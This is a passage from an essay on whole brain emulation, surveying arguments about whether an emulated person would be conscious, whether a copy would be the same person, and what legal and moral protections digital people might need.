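Karnofsky expects his view to be fairly common among philosophers. He cites PhilPapers survey figures that match the 2009 results, in which 56.5 percent of respondents favoured physicalism and 27.1 percent non-physicalism. He assumes that the vast majority of physicalists would agree that a sufficiently detailed simulation of a human would be conscious, because few think consciousness requires biology.

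The 2020 survey suggests that "vast majority" is too strong. It covered 1,785 philosophers, about 1,000 of whom answered the questions on consciousness and AI.

| Topic | Share who accepted or leaned towards each answer |
|---|---|
| The mind | Physicalism 51.9%, non-physicalism 32.1% |
| Consciousness | Functionalism 33.0%, dualism 22.0%, identity theory 13.3%, panpsychism 7.5%, eliminativism 4.5% |
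| Whether some future AI systems are conscious | Yes 39.2%, no 26.8% |

Identity theorists are physicalists who think that an experience is a certain kind of brain state, so many of them would expect a computer to lack it. Eliminativists deny that consciousness, as people usually think of it, exists. If everyone who chose functionalism, identity theory or eliminativism was a physicalist, and nobody chose more than one, functionalists would make up about 65 percent of that group and identity theorists 26 percent.

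Karnofsky's reasoning also leaves out physicalists who think consciousness needs a particular kind of hardware, though not living cells. But some non-physicalists agree with him, as he points out, and Chalmers is one of them. His claim that the view is common but not universal looks right, though the survey did not directly test it. Its question about uploading was whether the person would survive, and someone could believe that an upload would be conscious but would be a different person.

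The experts Caviola and Saad surveyed were more confident. Their median estimate was an 88 percent chance that some brain simulations could in principle have experiences, compared with 85 percent for other designs such as brain-like chips and 70 percent for machine learning systems. The mean for brain simulations was lower, at 81 percent, because a minority had much stronger doubts. Participants' reasons included the gradual replacement argument. But the sample probably leans towards people who already found the idea plausible.

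The public may be much more sceptical. In PRISM's *A Future with Digital Minds?*, a discussion of the survey, Caviola says that only about 23 percent of people think AI consciousness is possible in principle. Yet Caviola and Saad also cite a survey in which the median American and the median AI researcher both gave a 50 percent chance that conscious AI would exist by 2050. Answers seem to depend heavily on how researchers ask the question.

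Chalmers expects people to become convinced that an emulated person would be conscious if partial uploading ever becomes common. They would see friends and relatives with partly electronic brains behaving normally, and few would seriously think that these people had lost their inner lives. He is probably right about how people would react, but someone who had lost their inner life in this way would behave just as normally.

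## The case that an emulated person would not be conscious

Several philosophers and neuroscientists think an emulated person might behave normally but have no inner life. John Searle thought that running a program could not by itself produce understanding. Others think consciousness requires living matter, electrical rhythms that spread across the brain, or a physical pattern of cause and effect that ordinary computers lack.

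### The Chinese room

Searle, an American philosopher, published his argument in 1980. He imagines himself in a room with a set of rules for responding to Chinese characters that people slip under the door. He knows no Chinese, but he matches the characters by shape and follows the rules to send back sensible answers, so the people outside think the room contains a Chinese speaker. As the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* explains, he is doing just what a computer does when it runs a program. Searle concluded that a program might make a computer appear to understand language but could not make it understand.

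His target was "strong AI", the view that a computer with the right program literally has a mind. He accepted "weak AI", which the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Chinese Room Argument* compares to using computers to study the weather. He later set out his reasoning in steps:

1. Programs work by syntax, which means handling symbols according to their form.
2. Minds have semantics, which means that their thoughts are about something.
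3. Syntax is not enough for semantics.
4. Running a program is therefore not enough for having a mind.

Most critics attack the third step, which the room is supposed to support. According to the "systems reply", Searle is only one part of a larger system, and the whole system understands Chinese. Searle answered that if he memorised the rules and worked outdoors, the whole system would be inside him, and he still wouldn't understand a word of Chinese. Defenders say that his head would then contain two minds, and that the English-speaking one would know as little about the other as people know about their own neurons.

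The "robot reply" connects the program to cameras and limbs, so that its symbols can refer to things in the world. Searle objected that the camera would only send him more symbols.

In the "brain simulator reply", which comes closest to whole brain emulation, the program reproduces every neuron firing in a Chinese speaker's brain. Searle responded by imagining that he operates a network of water pipes instead of using a rulebook. Each junction stands for a synapse, and he opens and closes valves according to instructions until the right answer comes out. He thought it obvious that neither he nor the pipes would understand Chinese. In his view, the simulation would copy the pattern of firing but leave out the brain's power to cause understanding. He allowed that an artificial machine might also have this power.

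It is less obvious than Searle thought that the pipes understand nothing. The detailed brain model that Zanichelli and colleagues describe needs $1.4\times10^{19}$ operations for each second of brain activity. If the man turning the valves did one operation a second, he would take about 440 billion years to simulate one second of the Chinese speaker's brain activity, more than 30 times the age of the universe. Nobody has reliable intuitions about whether such a system understands, and the man is in no position to judge.

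Chalmers challenges the third step. A recipe is also a string of symbols, and no string of symbols is crumbly, but following the recipe can produce a crumbly cake. Likewise, a running program is a physical process with causes and effects, so it has more than syntax. This doesn't prove that the program understands anything, but it means Searle's steps can't rule out that it does.

### What a simulated storm lacks

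Searle also compared a simulated brain to a simulated rainstorm, which gets nobody wet. But a simulated calculator really does add numbers, as a commenter on the forum post *Contra Anil Seth on AI Consciousness* notes, so the comparison proves nothing until someone shows that consciousness is more like rain than like arithmetic.

Kanai and Ma (2026), in *Intrinsic Computational Functionalism and Simulated Consciousness*, offer a more careful reply. They distinguish three relations that people often run together:

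- In external simulation, an observer interprets a machine's states as standing for something else, such as air pressure.
- In implementation, the machine's states change as the original's would for every relevant input, and not just in one recorded run.
- In intrinsic realisation, those states are also real divisions in the machine that affect what it does next, whatever anyone takes them to mean.

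A film of neurons firing is only an external simulation. If someone alters one frame, the next frame stays the same. But if someone alters the number that stores a synapse's strength in an emulation, the emulated person may then say something different.

Kanai and Ma argue that if consciousness depends on a system's own causal and computational organisation, any machine that truly has the same organisation will be conscious too, even if people call it a simulation. They do not conclude that every simulated brain would be conscious. Anyone who rejects their argument has to identify what the simulation lacks. Searle said little about this beyond referring to the brain's causal powers, but later critics have made specific proposals.

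### Metabolism and self-maintenance

In *Conscious artificial intelligence and biological naturalism*, Anil Seth, a neuroscientist at the University of Sussex, defends the view that only living things are conscious, though perhaps not all of them. On this view, an emulated person would not be conscious because it would lack life. Seth thinks materials other than carbon might support life, so he doesn't rule out conscious machines that are in some sense alive.

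He argues in part that brains do not divide cleanly into software and hardware. A program gives the same result on any suitable computer because engineers designed computers that way. In a brain, the signals and the material affect each other constantly. Nitric oxide, which carries signals between neurons, passes straight through cell membranes, so a silicon replacement would have to detect it in an enormous number of places. Some neurons may fire partly to stop harmful by-products of their metabolism from building up, so a spike that affects other neurons may also help keep the cell alive.

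This challenges Sandberg and Bostrom's assumption of scale separation. Seth doubts that evolution produced brains whose finer workings a model can safely ignore, and suggests measuring whether fine details improve predictions of large-scale brain activity. If they do, an emulation will need more detail and more computing power. But this part of his case mostly concerns whether anyone can build an accurate emulation, and does not show that an accurate one would not be conscious.

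Seth's other argument is meant to show why consciousness in particular depends on life. He thinks that people perceive the brain's best guesses about the causes of its sensory signals. The brain also predicts signals from inside the body, and uses those predictions to keep quantities such as blood pressure within safe limits. He regards emotions as the way this regulation feels. This regulation continues down to single cells, which constantly rebuild their own parts and the membranes around them. This property is called autopoiesis, and a car factory lacks it because it makes cars but doesn't make itself.

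Seth links cells with perception through the free energy principle, a mathematical theory of how living things keep themselves intact. According to this theory, a cell staying alive and a brain correcting its predictions both minimise a quantity called free energy. Seth suspects the two processes are in some sense physically the same, but acknowledges that the principle's larger claims remain controversial.

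Seth mentions uploading mainly as an example of the wish to live forever, but his account of simulation applies directly to whole brain emulation. A computer can model digestion without digesting any food, and could model metabolism without keeping anything alive. Alex O'Connor's interview page *Why AI Will Never Be Conscious* reports that a complete simulation of a brain would have to include metabolism, because some neurons interact with it. Seth argues that even an exact simulation would be guaranteed to be conscious only if computation is sufficient for consciousness, which is the point in dispute. Physically rebuilding the relevant mechanisms in enough detail would produce consciousness, but that would be closer to making an artificial organism than to running a program.

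Researchers have challenged Seth's argument in published commentaries. Godfrey-Smith (2025), in *Biological Naturalism Without the Primacy of Prediction*, welcomes the biological approach but considers Seth's reliance on prediction "probably a wrong turn". Kleiner, in *Defining Biological Naturalism*, objects that most of the properties Seth discusses may not be unique to living systems. *Diverse Intelligence* points to hybrids of evolved and engineered material, and argues that nobody is likely to find convincing limits on what consciousness can be made of.

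Seth anticipates some of this. He allows that apparently basic properties of living matter may turn out to be patterns of organisation at a finer level, but says life would still matter because those patterns are what make something alive. That is a large concession, because a functionalist could accept it and ask for a more detailed copy. They would then disagree only about whether a computer can have such a pattern or can only describe it.

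Saad's *In Search of A Biological Crux for AI Consciousness* adds that consciousness could be closely linked to biology in many ways without ruling out conscious AI. For example, feelings may have evolved to regulate bodies, but that would not show that only a body can have them. Seth notes that every known conscious being is alive. They are also all products of evolution, and as far as anyone knows they all have neurons, so the pattern doesn't show which of these features matters. A brain in dreamless sleep is alive but not conscious, seemingly because it has lost a kind of activity.

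### Electrical rhythms

Peter Godfrey-Smith, a philosopher at the University of Sydney, thinks an emulation would lack the slow rhythms that span large parts of the brain. In *Biology, Brain Rhythms, and Consciousness* (2026), he distinguishes them from the faster signals that pass from cell to cell. During these rhythms, charged particles flow back and forth across the membranes of many cells in coordination. Electrodes on the scalp can detect these rhythms. They influence when neurons fire, and the firing also influences them.

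Many neuroscientists think the rhythms are a by-product, like the hum of an old computer. Godfrey-Smith admits that the question is unsettled, but offers three kinds of evidence that they do more:

- Rhythms change with sleep, anaesthesia and attention in people, and also in flies, bees and octopuses.
- Researchers could tell which object a fly was attending to from its brain rhythms. When they used a reward circuit to switch its attention to a less interesting object, the rhythms changed too.
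- People did better at memory tasks when a device on the scalp made one of their slow rhythms more synchronised.

Only the memory experiment altered a rhythm directly, and it measured memory rather than experience. Jellyfish-like animals also have simple rhythms and are probably not conscious, so rhythms alone cannot be enough for consciousness.

An emulation could calculate these rhythms, but Godfrey-Smith argues that calculating them is different from having them. He thinks that to have them, a machine would need new hardware with something like cell membranes, in which the size and shape of the parts affected the rhythms. The machine might not have to be fully alive.

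Defenders of emulation can reply that a good model would include the rhythms' effect on every neuron. Godfrey-Smith would then have to explain why the flow of charge matters apart from its effects. He accepts that a computer can give cell-to-cell signals "a kind of physical reality". But on ordinary chips, an emulated spike and an emulated rhythm would both be numbers that change other numbers. If the spike is real in his sense, it is hard to see why the rhythm isn't. His distinction between signals and rhythms works better for brain-like chips, which can send physical pulses between artificial neurons but have no membranes for a rhythm to flow across.

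### Integrated information theory

Integrated information theory (IIT) gives the most exact reason for doubting that an emulation would be conscious. The neuroscientist Giulio Tononi developed it, and *Integrated information theory (IIT) 4.0* (Albantakis, Barbosa and colleagues, 2023) sets out the current version. The theory identifies consciousness with the way a physical system's parts affect one another, regardless of what the system is made of or what it can do.

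The theory starts from experience. Its supporters hold that every experience belongs to its subject, is specific, forms a single whole, and has definite limits and a structure. They then look for physical systems with matching properties.

In integrated information theory, parts form a whole only if cutting the connections between them changes how they behave. Two switches that always copy each other's last position form a whole, because they behave differently once disconnected. If each switch keeps its own position instead, disconnecting them changes nothing, so they are not one system. For larger systems, theorists look for the cut that makes the least difference. If that cut makes no difference, the system as a whole has zero integrated information and is not conscious. If several overlapping sets of parts are integrated, only the set with the most integrated information is conscious.

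In *Evaluating Artificial Consciousness through Integrated Information Theory*, Marshall, Findlay and colleagues (2025) argue that integrated information theory (IIT) explains some puzzling facts about brains. The cerebellum has more neurons than the cortex, but people can be conscious without it. Its circuits work largely separately, so they have little integration. In some seizures, huge numbers of neurons fire together and the person loses consciousness. IIT's explanation is that the brain then has too few different states available.

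### A four-part system and its emulation

*Dissociating Artificial Intelligence from Artificial Consciousness* (Findlay, Marshall and colleagues, 2024) applies IIT to a tiny system and to a computer that simulates it perfectly. The system has four on-off units, P, Q, R and S, which act directly on one another. It has $2^4 = 16$ possible states, so a table of 16 rows can show which state follows each one.

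The computer has 117 units. Marshall and colleagues describe how it works:

1. Four units hold the current state of the simulated P, Q, R and S.
2. Other units store the table as a program.
3. A selecting circuit combines the program with the current state to find the next one.
4. The result waits in a buffer until a clock lets it replace the old state.

Each simulated step takes eight updates of the computer, but the two systems go through the same sequence of states forever.

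| | Original system | Computer simulating it |
|---|---|---|
| Units | 4 | 117 |
| Is it one integrated whole? | Yes | No, it breaks into 24 small ones |
| Quantity of consciousness, on IIT's scale | 391 | At most 6 in any fragment |

*From cacophony to hierarchy* (Chandaria, Muñoz Morán and colleagues, 2026) cites the figure of 391. The computer splits into smaller systems because its parts affect one another through a few bottlenecks. Findlay's team also replaced the target with a different four-unit system. The new target had a very different causal structure, but the computer's stayed much the same because reprogramming it changed the stored values and not the wiring. Grouping the computer's parts into larger components didn't make its causal structure match the target's either.

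Marshall and colleagues argue that such a computer, if made large enough, could simulate anything but would still be fragmented. An emulated person running on it would describe a vivid inner life, while the machine would contain at most many tiny experiences, none of them the person's. Tononi and Koch, in *Consciousness* (2014), compare such an emulation to a simulated star, which does not bend space around the computer.

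Applying this to a real emulation is an extrapolation, because nobody has calculated the integrated information of a modern data centre. There are about $8\times10^{34}$ ways to divide even 117 units into two groups, so theorists have to rely on shortcuts.

Kanai and Ma's approach suggests a deeper objection, which is that changing one emulated neuron still changes the neurons it connects to. Supporters of IIT reply that an emulated neuron is not a proper unit, since the circuits that store and update it have no integration of their own. The strength of that reply depends on whether the theory's mathematics follows from its starting points. Someone can agree that every experience is a single whole without agreeing that IIT's formula measures wholeness.

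IIT is more favorable to consciousness in brain-like hardware. According to *What we are is more than what we do* (2021), a silicon brain with a causal structure very similar to a natural brain's would be conscious in the same sense as a person. Marshall and colleagues plan to study neuromorphic machines, which lack an ordinary computer's bottlenecks. But a machine described as brain-like may not qualify. In Intel's Hala Point, for example, each processing core updates thousands of artificial neurons in turn, whereas IIT seems to require separate physical parts that act on one another directly.

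If integrated information theory (IIT) is right, moving an emulated person from a machine that supports consciousness to an ordinary one could end their consciousness without changing what they say or do.

### The dispute over IIT

In 2023, more than 100 researchers signed an open letter calling IIT pseudoscience. They objected that its central claims were untested and that it implied consciousness in some very unlikely things. For example, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson showed that a simple grid of logic gates, doing nothing anyone would call intelligent, could have more integrated information than a human brain if it were big enough. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Integrated Information Theory of Consciousness* treats this as a major objection. Tononi accepted that such a grid would be conscious.

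Supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) point to its successful predictions. In one test, researchers send a magnetic pulse into the brain and measure the complexity of the electrical response. The response is usually complex in people who are awake or dreaming, and simple under many anaesthetics and in dreamless sleep. Doctors can use this test on patients who cannot communicate. Marshall and colleagues say that only IIT predicted the pattern in advance, but concede that many newer theories now claim to explain it.

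A large experiment published in *Nature* in 2025 tested IIT against global workspace theory, which ties consciousness to information being shared widely across the brain. Supporters of both theories agreed on the predictions beforehand. The back of the brain held information about what people were seeing, as IIT predicted, but the researchers did not find the sustained synchrony IIT also predicted there. Global workspace theory failed some of its tests too.

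"Pseudoscience" is too harsh a word for integrated information theory (IIT), which makes predictions that can fail and sometimes do. But these experiments tested its claims about where and when activity occurs in human brains. Even if all those claims are correct, IIT could still be wrong about computers.

### Where each view breaks the replacement argument

If surgeons replaced a brain's neurons one by one with silicon devices, these critics would object at different points.

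| View | What it rejects |
|---|---|
| Searle | That experience could not fade while the patient went on talking normally |
| Seth | Mainly that a silicon device could do everything a neuron does |
| Godfrey-Smith | That a brain made of silicon parts would work as before |
| IIT | That the patient would stay conscious if a single ordinary computer took over the work of all the devices |

Under IIT, the patient could stay conscious through the surgery, provided that each device was a proper physical unit and acted on its neighbours as the neuron it replaced had. If each device contained an ordinary processor, the patient might lose consciousness during the operation. The loss could be sudden, because a small change can alter which set of parts has the most integrated information. Chalmers does not find such sudden losses credible. *Ascribing Consciousness to Artificial Intelligence* (2015)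 uses gradual replacement to argue against IIT for similar reasons.

Seth and Godfrey-Smith's objection is practical, which makes it easier to test. In *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?*, the philosopher Eric Schwitzgebel describes a version of biological naturalism which holds that computers cannot achieve some sophisticated ability that consciousness requires. A digital person who could do everything a human does would be strong evidence against that version.

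A working emulation would also weaken the practical objection by showing that a computer can calculate everything about a neuron that affects behaviour. A device could then make the same calculations and, with suitable equipment, release the right chemicals and produce the right electric fields. Building it might never be feasible, but the surgery would be possible in principle. Biological naturalists would instead have to deny that the patient would notice any loss. Seth already mentions this option, citing Ned Block's objection that the replacement argument begs the question. Seth adds that a person's experience can change without the person experiencing the change.

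### Whether any observation could decide

Most of these critics accept that an emulation could behave just like a person without being conscious, so its behaviour can't settle their disagreement with functionalists.

Researchers would also have difficulty testing in living people whether rhythms matter in themselves. If they changed a rhythm while every neuron kept firing as before, the volunteer would give the same report whether or not the rhythm mattered, as with Chalmers's imagined switch. If the firing changed too, the rhythm might have mattered only because of its effect on the neurons.

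Integrated information theory (IIT) faces a similar difficulty. Marshall and colleagues say that silent neurons contribute to experience as long as they could fire. Disabling them should therefore alter the experience immediately, even if they would have stayed silent. The volunteer could not report the difference.

Scanning the emulation wouldn't settle the question either. Researchers could send a simulated magnetic pulse into the emulated brain, and an accurate emulation would produce a complex response. Functionalists might count that as evidence of consciousness, but supporters of integrated information theory (IIT) would call it a simulated result and insist on testing the chips running the emulation.

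Indirect evidence is still possible. If one theory kept correctly predicting when people are conscious while its rivals failed, it would be reasonable to trust it more about machines. Marshall and colleagues defend extrapolating from IIT on these grounds. But theories can make the same predictions about every human brain and different ones about computers, because no experiment on people separates a brain's causal structure from its living cells or from the computations it carries out.

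Chandaria and colleagues, who include Seth and several researchers at Google DeepMind, therefore recommend estimating the probability that a system is conscious instead of giving a yes-or-no answer. They sort theories by the level of description each considers decisive: behaviour, computation, physical causal structure, the whole organism, or the organism in its environment. Their estimates of the probability that today's language models are conscious range from below 1 percent to about 80 percent, depending on how one weighs the levels and interprets the evidence.

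As a simplified example, suppose someone gives a 50 percent chance to theories on which the right behaviour or computation is enough for consciousness, 20 percent to theories that require the right physical causal structure, and 30 percent to theories that require life. They should then give an accurate emulation on ordinary chips about a 50 percent chance of being conscious. If the emulation ran instead on hardware with a separate, directly connected circuit for each neuron, and that hardware reproduced the brain's causal structure, the chance would rise to 70 percent, even though nobody could tell which hardware was in use by talking to the emulated person.

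## Whether the copy would be the same person, and what it would be owed

Someone who was sure an emulation would be conscious might still refuse a brain scan, because the conscious being on the computer might be somebody else. Chalmers illustrates the problem with a twin who matches him molecule for molecule. The twin would have the same kinds of experience, but Chalmers would still be dead if somebody killed him and spared the twin. Philosophers say the two are qualitatively identical, meaning exactly alike, but not numerically identical, because there are two of them. An upload could therefore be a person, and have a person's rights, without being the person who was scanned.

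### One scan and two copies

Suppose Ana, a lawyer, has her brain sliced and scanned on Monday, which destroys it. On Tuesday a company starts two emulations from the scan, in separate virtual rooms. Both remember Ana's childhood and falling asleep at the clinic. By evening one has a headache and the other doesn't. The main theories of survival give Ana very different news:

| View | What survival requires | What happened to Ana |
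|---|---|---|
| Biological | The same brain or living body continues | She died on Monday, and both copies are new people |
| Psychological | Memories, plans and character carry over in the right way | Both copies qualify, but they can't both be her |
| Closest continuer | Someone later is more closely related to her than anyone else is | The copies tie, so probably neither is her |
| Further fact | Something beyond body and psychology, such as a soul | She could be either copy or neither, and no test would show which |
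| Parfit | Identity is not what matters | Neither copy is her, but what matters in survival continues in both |
| Branching | A person can have several later selves | She continues as both, though they are now separate people |

The psychological view has a logical problem when there are two copies. If Ana were the same person as both, the copies would be the same person as each other, yet only one has a headache. Some defenders add that a person survives only if exactly one later person continues their psychology. Ana would then survive if the company started one copy, but die if an employee in another building started a second, even though the second copy had no effect on the first.

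The philosopher Derek Parfit thought such cases show that people are wrong to worry about identity. As Chalmers explains, Parfit considered a patient whose brain hemispheres end up working in separate bodies. In his view, neither person is identical to the patient, but the patient is related to each of them in the way that matters in ordinary survival. A second successful copy therefore can't make the first a failure. The branching view gives Ana much the same reassurance, but says she survives.

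If the scan had left Ana's brain intact, most people would call the woman who walked out of the clinic Ana and the emulation a copy. Chalmers bases an argument against destructive uploading on this judgment. If the emulation isn't Ana while she is alive, it is hard to see how killing her could make the emulation Ana. He thinks the best reply is Parfit's, that she survives in both. But that reply makes it harder to justify giving the woman with the original brain a better claim to Ana's house and friends.

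### Replacing the brain gradually

Chalmers also argues the other side, imagining that surgeons replace 1 percent of Dave's brain each month with silicon circuits that do the same work. The first month's operation surely doesn't kill him, and no later month seems any worse, so after 100 months he should still be Dave. A critic who says that Dave survives to a smaller and smaller degree has to explain why the same isn't true of everyone else, since all brains replace their matter over the years.

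The surgeons could then work faster, finishing in hours, minutes or seconds. If none of these changes in speed makes the difference between life and death, the person should also survive having the whole brain replaced at once. But someone who is certain that instant destruction kills can equally well argue in reverse that slow destruction does too, since every neuron ends up dead either way.

Chalmers thinks the pessimist does better to argue that the intermediate stages matter. A ship whose planks are replaced one by one seems to remain the same ship, while a duplicate built from scratch seems to be a new one. Chalmers is reasonably confident that a person would survive gradual uploading. He leans towards the same view of destructive uploading, but would hesitate to undergo it.

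Gradual uploading may never be available, since all existing ways of mapping synapses need dead tissue. It also wouldn't settle the question of copies. Once Dave's mind was running on a computer, somebody could duplicate it, and he would be in Ana's position.

### What philosophers think

Most philosophers with an opinion on uploading think it is death, according to the 2020 PhilPapers survey (Bourget and Chalmers 2023, *Philosophers on Philosophy*). The survey also asked about a teletransporter that destroys a person and rebuilds them from new matter.

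| | Survival | Death | Other | Answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A digital emulation replaces the brain | 27.5% | 54.2% | 18.4% | About 1,000 |
| Teletransporter | 35.2% | 40.1% | 24.8% | About 1,600 |

These answers are surprising at first, because 43.7 percent favoured a psychological view of identity, which gives reason to think that a faithful, conscious upload would be the same person. Only 19.1 percent favoured a biological view and 14.9 percent a further-fact view. Some of those who answered "death" probably doubted that the upload would be conscious. The teletransporter figures fit this explanation, since fewer philosophers called that death, and the machine also destroys the original but produces a living body. However, different groups answered the two questions, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

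### Who would volunteer for a fatal scan

A rough calculation shows who would have the most reason to accept the risk. Let $p$ be the chance that the scan works, that the emulation is conscious, and that it is the same person in whatever sense the volunteer cares about. Suppose that the law guarantees every upload a life until 100 years after the original's birth, as Karnofsky proposes. Counting only years of life, the scan is worth it if

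$$p > \frac{\text{years left without the scan}}{\text{years guaranteed on the server}}.$$

A healthy 30-year-old who expects another 50 years would need $p$ to be above 50/70, or 71 percent. A 70-year-old with six months to live would need only 0.5/30, or about 2 percent. In his sketches of digital life, Karnofsky likewise imagines that the first volunteers would be adventurous or terminally ill, and that others would follow because their friends had gone or because a job required it.

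Hanson's economy needs only about 1,000 scanned people, so widespread refusal wouldn't prevent it. Refusal could still affect the quality of the people scanned, because the best lawyer in the world might be healthy and unwilling to be scanned.

Alice, an early volunteer in Karnofsky's story, nearly cancels at the last minute. After the upload, she says she fell asleep at the clinic and woke on a mountainside without her back pain. A new person with Alice's memories would say the same, so her account isn't evidence that she survived. She makes a better point about why she feared death: nobody like her would be left, her plans would come to nothing, and her friends would lose her. None of that has happened, whether or not she is numerically the same Alice.

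*The personal identity dilemma for transhumanism* argues that this kind of reassurance creates a problem for transhumanists, who hope to use technology to overcome human limits such as ageing. They defend uploading by saying that a person is just a psychological or physical pattern. But if Parfit is right, personal survival on that view doesn't matter in the way people tend to suppose, so the usual reason for uploading disappears. Alice has other reasons, but somebody who simply wants not to die may find them disappointing.

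Uploads would also be a biased sample of opinion about whether people survive uploading. Most would come from people who already believed that they do, so a digital population might agree on this almost unanimously and write its laws accordingly.

### Whether copies would accept being temporary

The temporary copy in Karnofsky's story protests that it wanted to make a copy, not to be one. On the branching view, the person failed to plan for this outcome, because someone who makes 99 temporary copies has 100 futures and is a temporary copy in 99 of them.

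The original compares the copy's end to a night's sleep, which is fairly persuasive if the copy has existed for only a day. After ten years, the copy would have friendships and opinions nobody else shared, and ending it would look much more like killing someone, even on Parfit's view. Employers who wanted cooperative copies would therefore choose people who didn't mind the arrangement and keep the jobs short.

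In his Cold Takes FAQ, Karnofsky answers whether his digital copy would be him with "Sort of, but it doesn't really matter much." He reasons that digital people could transform the world whether or not anyone identified with their copies. That is largely right about the economy, but views about identity would affect who supplied the copies and how long the copies could work before refusing to stop.

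### Why emulations have a stronger claim than other software

A being has moral status if what happens to it matters for its own sake. *The Interests of Digital Minds* gives the example of kicking over a small pyramid of pebbles, which might wrong the person who built it but can't wrong the pyramid.

*A Defense of the Rights of Artificial Intelligences*, by Schwitzgebel and Mara Garza, argues that if one being deserves less consideration than another, some relevant difference must explain why. Some possible AIs would not differ from humans in any such way, so they would deserve similar consideration. An accurate emulation is the easiest example to defend, because it would have its original's attachments, plans and fears. For most other software, one would first have to show that it had any interests.

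The obvious remaining differences between an emulation and a biological person are what they are made of and how they came to exist. In *Sharing the World with Digital Minds*, Shulman and Bostrom (2020) argue that neither difference affects moral status if two beings have the same functions and the same conscious experience. Biological naturalists could accept this and still deny emulations moral status, because they think an emulation has no conscious experience.

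Sandberg told Live Science, for its article *Uploading the Mind*, that it is better to assume emulated people deserve rights, even if we doubt that they feel anything. This is sensible when we are deciding whether to hurt one, since cruelty to a conscious person is much worse than unnecessary kindness to a program. It is less obviously right for votes and public money, which other people would have to share.

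### Damaged, unfinished and animal emulations

Researchers will probably emulate animals long before people. Sandberg (2014), in *Ethics of brain emulations*, proposes judging the treatment of virtual animals by analogy with real ones. His rule, quoted in BioEdge's *Great suffering software!*, is to assume that an emulation could have the same mental properties as the original and treat it accordingly. Under this rule, a virtual mouse would get the same protection as a laboratory mouse.

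The rule would require little for today's models, because most laboratories can do as they like with flies and worms. In the survey that Bourget and Chalmers report, 34.5 percent of philosophers thought that at least some flies are conscious and 38.4 percent rejected this. For worms, the figures were 24.2 and 46.6 percent.

Analogies help less with failed emulations, which might have no biological counterpart. Sandberg worries about brain-damaged human emulations that may be unethical to switch off. According to BioEdge, he fears that large numbers of these "patients" could use up resources with no realistic hope of a cure.

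Bradley and Saad (2025), in *AI Alignment vs. AI Ethical Treatment*, imagine how bad the early stages could be. A company builds an emulation called Emma by averaging thousands of people's brain scans. At first her processing is too incoherent for beliefs or desires. After the equivalent of several million years of brain activity, she reaches a state like dreaming or psychosis, and she becomes coherent after about another million years.

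Emma is fictional, but Schons also expects the first emulations to combine data from many people. The timescale is less realistic, because at five times human speed, one machine would take 200,000 years to run a million years of brain activity. The company would need far better computers or a vast number of parallel copies. But even a few weeks of such a state could be terrible, and the emulation might be unable to tell anyone.

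### Karnofsky's sketch of legal protections

Karnofsky's Cold Takes FAQ describes a world in which regulators prepare well. Digital people have full legal rights and are nobody's property. They also have some specific protections:

- Each starts with a prepaid contract that keeps them running until at least 100 years after their original's birth, if they want it.
- At first, only adults may have themselves copied, and every copy must learn what it is and whom it can contact.
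- Their first surroundings must be free of violence and suffering, and they start with some money.
- The server's owner needs their consent for any significant change to those surroundings.
- The owner must stop running anyone who asks to stop existing.
- Digital people may copy themselves if the copies get similar guarantees, and the copies owe their creators nothing.

The contract needs careful wording. A company could keep its promise cheaply by running people slowly, since at a thousandth of human speed a 70-year contract would provide only 26 days of experience. Temporary copies would also be expensive, because the original would have to pay for decades of running time in case the copy decided to stay. If the company refunded unused years to the original, the original would have a financial reason to persuade the copy to stop.

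When the contract runs out, the owner may stop running the person, and so has the power of life and death over them. Chomanski (2022), in *Sims and Vulnerability*, counts someone as extremely vulnerable if they need something that only one other party can provide and that party is free to refuse. He thinks it can be acceptable to create emulations if institutions stop others from exploiting this vulnerability, and favours competing institutions over one central authority.

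A right to move to another server would help by giving each person a choice of providers. But moving would usually mean copying the person's data and deleting the old version, so anyone who considered that death could not safely use the right.

### Consent and ownership

Ana can agree to the scan on Monday, but Chomanski points out that an emulation can't consent to its own creation. Unlike newborn children, her copies will remember agreeing. Even so, that memory shouldn't bind them. People can withdraw from a medical trial after signing up, and a copy that wakes and learns it is the temporary one has a much better reason to change its mind.

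Consent to the scan itself is also doubtful, because nobody can tell the volunteer what they are risking. According to Live Science, Sandberg compares a destructive scan to assisted suicide with an unknown probability of success.

A scan that nobody has run is probably just data, so a company might reasonably own the disks that hold it. But anyone who stole the data could bring Ana into existence and do whatever they liked to her. The law would need to restrict who may run a scan, as well as protect digital people already running.

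Ana's two copies would also have equal claims to her house, savings and marriage, and equal responsibility for her debts. Requiring her to divide the property and debts before the scan would avoid some disputes, but her husband would have to decide for himself about the marriage.

### Deleting and pausing

*Can software suffer?*, a Cision press release about Sandberg's paper, lists as an unresolved question what happens if someone "kills" one version of an emulation while others keep running. On Parfit's view, how much is lost depends on how far the versions have diverged, from almost nothing for a copy that is a second old to most of what matters about a person for one that has lived apart for 20 years.

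Shulman and Bostrom warn that ordinary software practice would lead to mass deletion of digital minds. An owner could erase an outdated mind and immediately run a more profitable one on the same hardware. Huge numbers of mentally adult beings might then live for only days or weeks when they could have lived for centuries.

Pausing an emulation would be a cheap alternative to deleting it. A human emulation with long-term plasticity might take up 5 petabytes, which would cost about \$100,000 to store on disks at \$20 a terabyte. Running the same emulation on rented H100 chips would cost around \$350 million a year. The law could therefore require owners to store people instead of deleting them. But storage is little use to people if nobody ever restarts them, and BioEdge asks whether emulations could demand to be run from time to time.

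### Votes and public money

If each copy had a vote, a rich candidate could win an election by paying for enough copies of a loyal supporter. Shulman and Bostrom suggest that people who duplicate themselves might have to share their voting power with the copies, so if one person became a thousand, each would have a thousandth of a vote.

Giving a thousand copies of one person a single shared vote seems fair on the first day, when they all think alike. After 50 years, they would be a thousand different people still sharing that vote. A waiting period before each copy can vote might work better, as it does for children, but it would have to run in calendar time, because a copy running at 1,000 times human speed would live through 18 years in less than a week.

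Shulman and Bostrom point out that if digital people could multiply without limit, an equal basic income for everyone would soon fall below what a human needs. They suggest requiring anyone who makes a copy to first set aside enough money to support it, or limiting the number of permits to make copies. They test such rules by asking whether we would accept them for humans who could have a baby every few minutes.

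Shulman and Bostrom also argue that digital minds could have a stronger claim than humans to scarce resources, because the energy that supports one human for a month might support ten digital minds for a year. A forum post, *Questions about and Objections to 'Sharing the World with Digital Minds' (2020)*, objects that they blur two claims, that a single digital mind might benefit more than a human from the same resources and that digital minds might outweigh humans by number. Emulated people would probably enjoy life about as much as humans do, so their claim would depend on their numbers and on how few resources each one needs.

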